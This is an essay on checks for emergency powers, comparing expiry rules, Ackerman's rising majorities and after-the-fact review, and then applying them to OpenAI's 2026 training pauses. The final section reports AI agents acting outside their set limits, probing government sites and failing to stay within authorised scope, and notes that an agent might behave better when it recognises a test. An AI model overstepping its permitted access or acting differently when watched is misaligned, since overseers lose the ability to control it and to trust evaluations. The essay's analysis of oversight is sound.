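**A different body declares the emergency.** A government that gains power from an emergency shouldn't be the only judge of whether there is one. The disaster study supports this, since basic human rights suffered more where declaring an emergency was easy. The second body also needs different interests from the government's, which the EU's finance ministers lacked in 2020 when they approved an exception that benefited all their governments.

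**Fixed expiry** forces someone to decide again, which helps little if the same person decides. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran every year since it was declared in November 1979. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto that vote, as Donald Trump did in 2019 over the Mexican border. The British rule for Treasury directions is stricter, because a direction lapses after 28 days unless Parliament approves it.

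Parliaments may also renew emergency powers too readily. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and its parliament kept extending it for almost two years. When the state of emergency ended, a new law made versions of several emergency powers permanent.

**Rising majorities.** The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a solution to this in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). The government could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two months. The next two months would require 60 per cent, the two after that 70 per cent, and every later renewal 80 per cent. A government with 58 per cent of the seats would need some opposition votes to reach 60 per cent, and more than half of the opposition's votes to reach 80 per cent.

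Ackerman's rising vote thresholds can stop a governing party from prolonging an emergency by itself, but they do little when most of the opposition is frightened too. In July 2016, eight months into the French emergency and days after the attack in Nice, the National Assembly voted for another extension by 489 to 26, which would have met even his highest threshold. The thresholds can also end emergency powers while they are still needed, since just over a fifth of the legislature could eventually block renewal.

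South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which extensions after the first require the votes of 60 per cent of the National Assembly. The government never had to seek those votes during the pandemic because it relied for more than two years on a disaster law that let a minister extend the special measures a month at a time.

Trade law has the same weakness. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) argues that paying the cost of an escape clause signals that a country means to return to the rules, but that a country hit by a severe shock will abandon the agreement if the cost is too high. The paper also describes governments using antidumping measures, which are usually cheaper, instead of the main escape clause. A strict safeguard on one emergency power can therefore push governments towards another with fewer safeguards.

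**Review afterwards** has worked better when the money or powers are still in use. Germany borrowed heavily in 2021 under the pandemic exception to its debt limit, then moved €60 billion of unused borrowing rights to a climate fund. In November 2023 the Constitutional Court struck down the transfer, partly because the government hadn't sufficiently shown how the spending was connected to the emergency. Much of the money was still unspent, so the ruling affected what the government could spend.

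Canada requires an inquiry after every use of its Emergencies Act. The government invoked it on 14 February 2022 against protesters blocking the capital and revoked it nine days later. The inquiry found in 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold, but a federal judge found in 2024 that it had not. Reviewers can therefore disagree about whether an emergency existed even after examining the evidence. The prospect of the inquiry may have encouraged the government to give up the powers quickly, although the protest had also ended by then.

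No single safeguard deals with every kind of abuse. But past failures suggest that emergency power should end unless someone other than its holder renews it, and that a government should not be able to get the same powers by an easier route.

### Returning control to machines

People often want the final say when they delegate to an AI system. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 Americans, many of whom would let AI do a large part of a task while they kept approval or final authority. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of negotiation, some participants preferred an AI adviser to an AI that negotiated for them because they wanted to stay in control, even though this apparently led to somewhat worse results. The study describes this finding as suggestive.

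A company that develops AI has a strong reason to end a shutdown quickly, because it loses time and revenue while its systems are off. In 2026 OpenAI stopped work on its most advanced models several times after its agents acted outside the limits set for them.

On 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on the unreleased GPT-6 Astra where that work did not meet strengthened controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 18 August it announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning aimed at preparing its latest models for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*. The company began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September.

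The next pause was broader. After an incident on 20 September, OpenAI stopped all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved software tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

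As of 7 October, OpenAI did not appear to have announced that training had resumed, so the September condition had not publicly been met. The August pauses ended, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the safeguards were good enough by then. The incident on 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, is some evidence that they were not.

OpenAI set the September condition and also decides when it is met, which is the kind of arrangement the emergency constitutions guard against. But an AI company is tempted to give control back to its systems too soon, whereas a government is tempted to keep its emergency power too long. Automatic expiry would be the wrong safeguard for OpenAI because it would restart the systems whether or not anyone had fixed them. The pause should continue until someone outside the company's product teams confirms that the systems have passed a stated test.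 Outside evaluators could do this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged earlier in September to admit them to the company.

A simple test of this kind could give an agent 300 independent trial tasks. If it never exceeds its limits, we can be about 95 per cent confident that its true rate of violations is below 1 per cent. The trials would have to resemble real work closely, and an agent that recognised them as trials might behave better than usual. But outsiders could check the result, unlike a company's own confidence.
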